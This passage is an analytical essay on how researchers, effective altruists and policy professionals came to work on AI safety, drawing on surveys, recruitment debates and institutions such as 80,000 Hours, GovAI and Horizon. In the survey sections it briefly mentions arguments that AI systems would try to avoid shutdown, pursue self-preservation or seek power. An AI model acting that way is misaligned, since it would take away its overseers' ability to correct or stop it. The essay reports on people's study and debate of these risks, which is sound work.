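Researchers could agree with Russell and still carry on with their own work. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, two-thirds said his argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers were asked again in 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. They still did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

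In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, choosing 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates first argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers called it valid at some point, a generous count because it includes people who also called it invalid.

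Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take some new action at work. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates expressed surprise at how many replied and how many reported an effect.

Those are high figures for a single conversation, but Gates had no comparison group, and the researchers were answering the person who had interviewed them. The question also didn't cover which way their beliefs had moved. Of those who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the sceptics may have become more worried and others found better reasons not to worry.

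None of the 12 people who took new action had told Gates that they were interested in alignment research. Of the 13 who had expressed some interest, 11 answered the follow-up question, and none of them reported doing anything new. The numbers are small enough for this to be chance, but it should worry anyone who counts expressions of interest as recruits.

People who accepted the argument were not noticeably more willing to work on the problem. Among the 50 or so who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the first argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. Gates often didn't ask people who had rejected the arguments about working on alignment, so those among them who did answer were probably more receptive than the rest.

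Gates asked researchers what would lead them to work on alignment, and they wanted to know which problems were close to their existing interests and skills. Gates concluded that recruiters should offer concrete projects rather than general philosophical ideas. This supports the approach of *Concrete Problems*, although people are not always right about what would change their behaviour.

About three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gates described loosely as AI that could do any current human job. Nobody who thought AGI would never arrive was interested in working on alignment. Gates called expecting AGI approximately a prerequisite for concern, so a recruiter talking to someone who doesn't expect it needs to discuss that belief first.

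A researcher's specialty may also have made a difference. Among researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, 30% rejected the first argument, compared with 57% in computer vision. This may be because people who write reward functions have probably seen one go wrong. But each group had only 19 people, the gap almost disappeared for the second argument, and Gates did not trust most of the data on specialties.

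### Liking an argument and believing it

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns compared written and recorded versions of the case in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences and asked them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

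A series of technical essays by Jacob Steinhardt ranked first. Steinhardt, who had helped to write *Concrete Problems*, argued that AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways as they get larger. Gates's talk about the interviews was second, and Sam Bowman's article for researchers who work on language was third. The two pieces that argued most directly for existential risk ranked lowest. These were Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and, in last place, Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power. In their comments, participants complained of speculation, philosophy and an emphasis on fear, and asked for more evidence and more material from AI researchers.

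Gates and Burns liked Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces, and noted that effective altruists tended to like them too. They concluded that material that works for effective altruists may not work for machine-learning researchers, and called for more short technical introductions written by and for researchers.

The ranking is uncertain. Everyone went through the material in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk after Steinhardt's essays, so each rating may partly reflect what came before. Participants could also see the authors' names, and one reader of the study suggested swapping them to find out how much of the result was due to status. The mean scores for liking Steinhardt's essays and Gates's talk were 5.7 and 5.4, and a commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 29% of the time. That calculation treated the scores as coming from two separate groups, but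 the same people gave both, so a test comparing each person's two scores would have been better.

The researchers liked Gates's talk, which dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, so the study also does not show that they are unwilling to hear about extinction. They may have liked it partly because it reported other machine-learning researchers' views, including their objections. Being a machine-learning researcher did not guarantee an author a good score. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, came only sixth.

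Readers can like a piece without being persuaded by it, and a piece that avoids controversial claims is easier to like. Another commenter on the study asked how much each piece had shifted people's views on existential risk, which Gates and Burns had not measured.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 responses (about 10%). Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose passage described a dramatic near future. The fourth, the control, was a *WIRED*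 article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but it did not clearly change their minds more than the other passages did. Field took this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, while others see it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

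The study was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With the spread of answers that Field found, two groups of that size can easily differ by 0.7 points on a five-point scale by chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read would have to be very persuasive to show a clear effect. So the passages may have had no effect, or a modest one that the study could not detect.

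Field also suggested that many experts are sceptical because they do not know the safety literature. The abstract gives the example that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. This is a mistake, because in the paper's own results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

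People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation in their answers. Ignorance may cause scepticism, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The sample included about ten safety researchers, mostly from one Cambridge fellowship, who knew the terms well and were much more worried than the academics, so they could account for part of the correlation.

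### Appeal and directness

A commenter on Gates and Burns said that gentler introductions might persuade more researchers to work on safety, but that those researchers might choose topics that do less to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose 100 researchers read a technical introduction and ten start safety projects, two of which bear on catastrophic risk. Another 100 read a direct argument and four start projects, three of which bear on catastrophic risk. The better approach then depends on whether a recruiter counts all safety projects or only those that bear on catastrophic risk. None of the three studies provides real figures for this comparison. Gates came closest by asking about new actions at work, but didn't ask whether those actions related to catastrophic risk.

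Once a problem is well defined, someone who doubts the risk can solve it as well as someone who believes in it, but the doubter may then move on to work unrelated to safety. Arguing directly about the risk gives people a reason to keep working on safety, but it can also backfire, as it did when some people responded by building advanced AI themselves.

Readers of the study also disagreed about whether the gentle approach was honest. One suggested starting with claims that researchers would readily accept and letting them think through the implications, so that they might be more open to the full argument a few months later. Another found this alarming, because they thought recruiters should choose arguments for their truth rather than their persuasiveness. The first replied that sceptics were welcome to use the same method to promote the opposite view, and thought that drawing people's attention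 to a topic leaves them freer to disagree than pushing them towards a conclusion.

Anna Salamon's rule for CFAR, that a method should work at least as well once students know about it, is a reasonable way to settle this. A recruiter who sends a colleague Steinhardt's essays can add that some people think the questions they raise are relevant to human survival. If the essays would lose their appeal once the colleague knew this, the recruiter was relying on concealment.

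### How researchers' views have moved

The two largest recent surveys were published more than a year after researchers answered them. Grace and colleagues collected their answers in 2023 and published them in October 2025. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *What are AI researchers worried about?*

Support for safety research has grown since 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the share of researchers who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. But in all three years the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. One would expect this pattern if the idea of safety as ordinary technical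 work had spread further than Bostrom's argument, although AI systems also changed enormously over those years and gave people other reasons to want safety research.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by other misuse and misinformation. Most researchers (87%) thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks.

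These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. But O'Donovan and colleagues also objected that the earlier survey treated researchers as forecasters by asking them to estimate the probability of extinction. Some AI researchers had made similar complaints. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich noted that some of the questions assumed people would eventually build machines that can do every task. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

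In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers replied that they had asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different ways and got a median of 5% or 10% each time. This partly answers Dietterich, because not all four versions assumed that people would build such machines. It answers van Erven less well, because the questions were still vague and did not supply a mechanism.

There is less evidence about 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 more than 300 people attended an alignment workshop held just before NeurIPS, the largest yet in a series run by the research organisation FAR.AI. The opening remarks, published as *AI in 2025*, described an "explosion of interest" in alignment since the series began. But people who attend an alignment workshop provide little evidence about the views of the thousands at NeurIPS who do not.

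Progress in AI has probably done more than any essay to weaken the objection that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which 42% agreed with in Field's survey. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and the median answer gave it an even chance within 50 years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. If Gates was right that people rarely worry about AI risk until they expect AGI, results like this should make researchers easier to recruit, even if nobody improves the argument.

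People inside the AI companies were also making the direct argument. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, accused the companies in public posts of risking human extinction by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that the posts received more than 170 million views within days, that other Anthropic researchers backed the warning, and that the company's chief executive called for slower development.

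The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepted that many of the new proofs were correct, but denied that they showed AI could invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human help. He thought predictions that AGI would soon kill everyone were irresponsible.

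## How did effective altruism become a source of AI safety workers?

Effective altruism sent many people into AI safety who had set out to work on something else. In the 2019 EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for people in the movement, 57% of the respondents who had changed their main cause had moved away from global poverty, and most of those who changed seemed to have moved towards protecting the long-term future. People in EA had already accepted that they should change their work if someone showed them a way to do more good, whereas recruiters had to give machine-learning researchers a reason to leave work they liked.

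### From comparing causes to working on AI

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the movement's longtermist wing, the part most concerned with the far future. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) wrote that many people working on existential risk started from broad principles, such as caring about others, wanting rigorous research and taking the size of a problem seriously. Arguments about the far future and the technologies that could affect it then led them to AI or engineered pandemics.

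A recruit first has to accept that causes can be compared. Someone who gives to cancer research because a parent died of cancer, for example, has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. This step has nothing to do with AI, and many people who take it go on to work on malaria or factory farming.

The recruit then needs a way to make the comparison. 80,000 Hours looks at a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness, which can be multiplied together:

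good done by one more worker = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Here scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem, tractability is the percentage solved when total effort grows by 1%, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more worker increases total effort. One more worker adds 0.25% to a field of 400, about the size of AI safety in 2022, but 0.00025% to a field of 400,000. If the two problems are equal in scale and tractability, that worker does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field. This advantage shrinks as recruiting succeeds. In a field of 2,000, the next worker adds a fifth as much as in a field of 400.

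In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) applied these tests to AI. It compared the few thousand people working on the problem with the millions working on conventional social issues, and argued that people can still influence the outcome because laws and norms about AI are still forming. It added that it does not take such calculations literally.

A recruit cannot decide whether to work on AI safety by general reasoning alone, because the formula requires an estimate of scale that has to come from elsewhere. Two people may apply the tests equally well and choose different careers because one thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the other thinks it is 0.001%. To choose between those figures, a recruit has to judge the direct argument about AI systems that seek power, like anybody else. Training in EA mainly makes a small chance of an enormous disaster feel like a good enough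 reason to act.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so readers who came to its website to learn how to compare causes could also find that conclusion there.

People who accepted the answer then needed a job. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that the organisation had 50 staff, including four career advisers who planned about 300 calls for the following quarter. In the last three months of 2025, hiring managers contacted 647 people they had not known about until the organisation's headhunters found them. 80,000 Hours also surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board had supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. Not all these jobs were in AI safety, and some of the people might have found the same vacancies elsewhere, so these figures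 overstate the board's counterfactual impact.

University groups gave students friends who were asking the same questions. In the 2024 EA Survey, 40.5% of highly engaged respondents said an EA group had been important in getting them involved, compared with 19% of less engaged ones. For personal contact with other members, the figures were 60.9% and 26.5%. Moss warned in *EA Survey 2019* against taking a similar pattern as evidence that groups recruit more committed people. Someone who first hears about EA from a local group is likely to join it, and membership may itself make people more engaged.

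Open Philanthropy paid for much of this. It funded the organisers of student groups and, according to Wikipedia, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, with more than $20 million in donations up to 2025. It also influenced the priorities of EA organisations. In an anonymous 2023 survey, 23 leaders of EA organisations rated how far their organisation's priorities deferred to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and supports its groups. If Open Philanthropy became more worried about AI, a student might hear the same concern from a group organiser, a career adviser and a conference speaker without realising that all three depended on the same funder. Critics have objected to this concentration of funding.

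People who stayed in the movement were also a selected group. In the 2020 survey, more engaged respondents rated causes concerned with the long-term future higher, and causes such as global poverty lower, than less engaged respondents did. They may have changed their minds as they learned more, but people who disliked the turn towards AI may also have left. A year earlier, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in EA.

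### How people found effective altruism

Early on, effective altruism drew heavily on the rationalist community. In the 2014 EA Survey, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong, and about 3 to 5% through 80,000 Hours. By 2019, each accounted for 9.6%. By 2024, 80,000 Hours had risen to 15.8%, while LessWrong was still below 10%.

These totals combine veterans with newcomers, so the change is clearer when respondents are grouped by the year they first heard of EA. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, LessWrong accounts for a very large share of people who arrived up to about 2015. After that, both its share and the number of people it brought in fell, even though the movement was growing. 80,000 Hours introduced 9% of those who arrived in 2016, 13% in 2017 and 25% in 2018. The 2018 figure was probably too high, because the survey took place partway through the year.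 When Moss looked at the 2018 arrivals again a year later, the figure was 17%. In the 2024 survey, 80,000 Hours had introduced 24.6% of the most recent arrivals.

80,000 Hours may also look more important than it is because it sends its own readers to the survey. Without the respondents it referred in 2024, its share of first contacts falls from 15.8% to 11.5%. It is still a major source, and 53% of the remaining respondents said it had been important in getting them involved. Rationalist writing also remains a source, and the share who first heard of EA through Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024.

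The change affected what newcomers encountered first. LessWrong's readers often arrived through essays or fiction about reasoning. Of the 58 people who gave Moss details about hearing of EA through LessWrong, 24% mentioned Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Of the 92 who gave details about 80,000 Hours, 23% had been searching for something like "careers that do the most good". They already wanted to change the world and were looking for advice on how to do it, and from 2016 onwards the advice they found ranked AI first.

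The survey asks how people came to EA, and many respondents work on other causes or only donate. A rise in the share who come through 80,000 Hours therefore can't show how many AI safety researchers that organization produced.

### The dispute over skipping the philosophy

By 2022 some people in the movement thought this route to AI was needlessly long, because introductory courses often taught longtermism before explaining why AI might be dangerous. Nanda, whose two-claim pitch left longtermism out, worked full-time on AI safety despite doubting total utilitarianism and caring more about people alive now than about distant generations.

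Scott Alexander made a similar case in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cited Ajeya Cotra's estimate that AI capable of transforming the world had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If such a system were misaligned, it might kill people now under about 50 and everyone they know. He thought this was a stronger pitch than asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

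Alexander admitted that longtermism could sometimes change the answer. In his example, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. If people who might be born later also count, preventing the war is far better. But the options were equal for people alive today only because he made the poverty programme unrealistically effective. With seven billion people alive, reducing the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million saves 7,000 lives on average. Saving that many through the best charities would cost about $30 million, and Alexander thought the same money could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

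If that is right, concern for people alive today is enough to justify the work. But this depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. One of Nanda's readers made the related point that a problem can be important without anyone having a good plan for it. Many people in AI safety and biosecurity think careless work could make things worse. The same reader added that a campaigner against factory farming could respond to the pitch by saying that factory farming is important and neglected too. To persuade that person, a recruiter would still have to compare causes.

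Others worried about what recruits would do if the facts changed. In his reply to Alexander, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, argued for promoting goals rather than means. Environmentalists who learned in the 1970s to oppose nuclear power kept opposing it, although it is one of the best sources of clean energy. People who hear only that AI might kill them could decide that the risk is small compared with the benefits, and try to speed up AI. They could also neglect other ways the future could go wrong, such as people using well-aligned AI to lock in bad values. And if progress in AI slowed down, they might leave instead of moving to the next most important problem.

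MacAskill also doubted that existential risk was easier to promote than longtermism. In message tests on the educated public, the two ideas did about equally well, and the term "existential risk" did worse than "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk". He suggested promoting both ideas and seeing which caught on.

Zabel agreed with Nanda and Alexander, and asked what recruiters would do if they woke up with no memory of how they had entered the field. They would hardly choose to interest people in an imminent danger by starting with a demanding philosophy about something else. AI was also advancing quickly by then, so people needed less theory to take it seriously. She was also uneasy about introducing people to EA as an open question while expecting them to end up working on AI. Anna Salamon's rule against relying on concealment supports that concern. Recruiters could make the route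 through EA more honest by saying at the start where it usually leads.

The best counterargument Zabel could think of to recruiting people through existential risk alone was that, in 2022, she knew relatively few people working full-time on these risks who had been drawn in that way. By 2023 she knew more. The low number in 2022 is weak evidence against this approach, because most recruiters had spent the previous decade introducing people to EA first. She wanted to shift a moderate share of recruiting towards existential risk for a few years and keep the EA route open.

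One commenter disagreed with her publicly, partly because people who want money from EA funders have a reason to keep quiet. Nanda had conceded that a movement that settled on one pitch in the early 2010s might have taken much longer to reach AI, and the commenter shared this worry. Another commenter said that people trained in EA will take existential risk seriously as long as it is a top priority, but that people recruited only for existential risk have no comparable reason to notice when something else becomes more important.

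This is a strong objection, because the movement already made such a change when it turned to AI. How much it matters depends on how likely another one is. In 2023, 31 leading figures in EA estimated the chance that some cause deserves more than a fifth of the movement's resources but gets little attention. The median answer was 10% and the mean 26%. Even at the higher figure, not every recruit needs to look for the next cause. A programmer who tests AI models can leave that to others, as long as enough people are still looking and the programmer is willing to listen to them.

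### Separate movements

The 2023 estimates came from a survey of people invited to a planning meeting for the movement's leaders. Of 45 invitees, 41 replied, most of them in August. The organisers had invited Zabel and Niel Bowerman, who became chief executive of 80,000 Hours the following January, so some of those asked were in a position to act on the results. On average they wanted 47% of EA's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI. They also rated several statements about how EA and AI safety should relate, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement:

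| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should leave out EA ideas and assumptions | 5.4 |
| Top universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
| Some EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |
| EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas | 4.5 |

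Respondents wanted EA to keep talking about AI safety, but they did not think people should have to encounter EA to enter the field. Some thought that confusing the two harmed both. The last two statements scored only slightly above the midpoint, and opinions varied widely. The organisers warned that respondents had answered quickly and did not represent the whole movement.

Student groups did separate. CEA spun off its mentoring programme for organisers of AI safety groups into Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024. Open Philanthropy, which had already passed its funding for EA groups to CEA, then closed its university programme and handed the funding for most AI safety groups to Kairos. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes Kairos' replacement programme, which offers organisers money and mentoring. A student could now join an AI safety group whose organiser was paid and trained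 by people outside the main EA organisations, although the money still came from the same foundation.

Not all of these groups begin by talking about extinction. *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the views of organisers from 13 groups, describes one that presented itself as an exploration of AI's effects on society and introduced catastrophic risk gradually through the course readings. A physics professor joined to learn about reducing bias in her research and found that the subject was much bigger than she had expected. She had not compared causes or heard a pitch about the end of the world before joining.

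MacAskill (October 2025) wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, counted dozens of top universities that could support an AI safety group but still had none. In July 2026 they launched a project with Kairos to find students to start groups there.

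80,000 Hours changed too, announcing on 20 March 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it explained that its staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier, and wanted to help people influence the laws and norms around it before these became fixed. Articles on other causes would stay online and the job board would still list some other jobs, but the organisation would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It called the decision a bet that might fail, and admitted that other causes would become more neglected as a result.

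One critic thought 80,000 Hours had given up the exercise at the heart of EA: "They're now effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, and the organisation says it would change course if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. But an organisation that has almost stopped studying the alternatives is less likely to find out that one of them has become more important, and will have to rely on others to tell it, much like the recruits in the dispute over longtermism.

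As of its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours still considers itself part of the EA ecosystem, but its audience is much wider. It looks for able people who care about others impartially and take the size of problems seriously, and it presents AI to them as the main problem to work on. By contrast, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has promoted the movement's general principles rather than a single cause. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, after declines in 2023 and 2024, and that CEA had helped revive several university groups, including Stanford's. EA therefore remains active on campuses, though students can now enter AI safety without it.

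People now also enter AI safety for ordinary career reasons. MacAskill estimated that a technical safety researcher could have an exciting and prestigious job with starting pay of about $1 million a year, including shares, at some employers. He wanted EA to send more people into subjects with far fewer recruits, such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power.

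He also relayed an argument that others had made to him. The argument was that even within AI safety, people with an EA outlook tend to be much more useful than other researchers, because they look for important work that nobody is doing and some will make personal sacrifices to do it. Many of his examples were confidential, so he quoted a list of prominent researchers and writers with at least some connection to EA. The list is weak evidence without a similar list of successful people who had no connection to EA. It also includes Yudkowsky, who was working on AI years before effective altruism had a name.

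## How do people enter through policy, and what do they bring?

People who enter AI safety through policy often start from a concern they already have at work. For a security official it may be cyberattacks, for a competition economist the power of a few large companies, and for a consumer lawyer the chatbots that children use. They do not have to compare causes first, as effective altruists do, or become interested in a technical problem. A trade lawyer can spend years on export rules for computer chips without deciding whether AI might kill everyone.

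Recruiters seek these people out. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places experts in American policy jobs, runs a virtual programme partly for experienced policy professionals who have "recently become interested in AI", according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Horizon also organised a 2026 workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, whose topics included protecting children online. According to Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), many past participants went on to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship or to other Horizon programmes.

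This part of the field has grown quickly. Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's count of non-technical staff rose fivefold, and the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300.

### A research agenda for social scientists

The people who built the first of these institutions did start out concerned about extreme risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Yale in 2016 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In 2017 Dafoe told an effective altruism conference in Boston that superhuman AI in strategically important areas was likely within several decades and could pose existential risks. By 2018 the group was part of Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute.

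*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out an agenda for the new field. Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading lab expects a big push to give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. The lab and several governments would have to make decisions that nobody had yet prepared for, and governance research was meant to do that preparation.

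Dafoe described four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could help leaders take power from the public and keep it. AI could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it. Developers could build superhuman systems that did not share human values. And competition could force everyone to give up what they cared about to keep up with rivals.

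Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made only one of the four risks famous, that of misaligned systems. A historian of dictatorship, a nuclear strategist or an economist could start on one of the others with what they already knew. Dafoe also called all four risks negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The standard example is pollution, and economists and lawyers have long worked on how to make polluters pay for it. The harms from AI would be harder to deal with because they could cross borders and generations, so no single country could tax them away. In a Stanford talk announced in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe planned to argue that the work needed "the full body of social science and policy expertise".

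Dafoe said openly that the agenda focused on extreme risks because it was written for people who prioritized them, including many effective altruists. Dafoe added that this focus did not have to mean extreme outcomes were likely or the most important.

The agenda's boldest claim is that good institutions could radically reduce all four risks and might even eliminate them. A technical researcher could object that if nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, even the best institution can only stop people from building one. Dafoe's partial answer was that safety work takes time and money, which labs racing one another will be reluctant to spend. An agreement to slow down could therefore give technical researchers a chance to succeed, though they might still fail.

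GovAI now describes its purpose in uncontroversial terms, as helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* invites applicants from public policy, economics, cybersecurity, China studies, risk management and other fields. Applicants must be seriously interested in using their careers to help with that transition, but GovAI lists no required view about extinction. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 74 people took its three-month fellowships in 2025, and alumni of its programmes went on that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. GovAI does not say what share of its alumni these examples represent.

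A recent GovAI study shows what this kind of training can add. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a government can't tell from a test score how worried to be. Luca Righetti tried to estimate the harm that a given level of AI assistance could cause. Suppose AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and values each death at about $8 million. The estimate is very uncertain, although reviewers gave similar median figures. But officials can compare it with the cost of a safeguard, as they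 already do for road safety rules.

### Teaching AI to policy people, and policy to engineers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the center set out to combine data skills, foreign languages, national-security experience and technical expertise. CSET treats AI mainly as a security question, and much of its work is about China. An analyst can do most of this work without any opinion on whether machines will seek power. But in 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Its interim director, Helen Toner, wrote that AI insiders were talking about the subject more and more while policymakers hardly discussed it.

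Remco Zwetsloot trained as a political scientist, turned to AI after becoming convinced that it could greatly affect society, and helped recruit CSET's first staff. Many applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot thought government was losing good people this way and helped set up Horizon, which teaches people with technical knowledge how policy works.

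Zwetsloot described the fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, learning who makes decisions in Washington and how to write for them. They then talk to offices that might want them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full-time for a year or two.

The Horizon fellowship is open to historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers, and applicants need no policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists 2027 base salaries of $130,000 for most fellows and at least $190,000 for new senior fellows. Past fellows have worked at the Departments of Commerce and State, in congressional committees and at think tanks. Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or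 government jobs.

That figure is high partly because of how Horizon selected its fellows. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon had to choose people who would accept a public-sector salary in the long run, and that it avoided paying so much that it attracted people who wouldn't. Many of those fellows might have entered government without Horizon, though probably more slowly.

Not every Horizon fellow works on AI, either. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a fellow who had just finished a master's degree in biological threats and was going to a security think tank before a job in the executive branch. Someone like that could later be valuable to AI safety, because one of the field's main worries is that AI will help people make biological weapons. But it would be a mistake to count all of Horizon's alumni as AI safety workers.

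### Inside government

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British institute needs both machine-learning researchers and civil servants. The researchers tested more than 30 models from the leading companies in two years, according to Longterm Wiki, and civil servants do much of the other work. According to *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ben Carroll worked at the Ministry of Defence and led work on AI regulation in the science department before joining the institute, where Carroll manages relations with national-security bodies in Britain and abroad. Carroll also became a senior fellow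 at IAPS in 2026, so these fellowships can take experienced people from government as well as send new people into it.

Some of the institute's contribution is administrative. Eight of its staff served in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), alongside five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Dozens of scientists and government representatives from many countries contribute to that report, and organising them and getting the text finished takes skills that a talented theorist may lack. The institute also gives work to newcomers. It was one of the organisations that supplied projects for GovAI's fellows in London in the summer of 2026, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

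The American government still has too few AI experts. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the government was trying to catch up (CNAS 2025, executive summary). Horizon responded in 2026 with an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive-branch offices as soon as possible instead of after months of training. Horizon explained in a notice republished by Opportunity Desk that the latest models had drawn public attention to AI's security implications, and that agencies lacked staff who understood AI and cybersecurity. A recruit could accept that argument without having heard of the Sequences.

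### Why chips became a favoured tool

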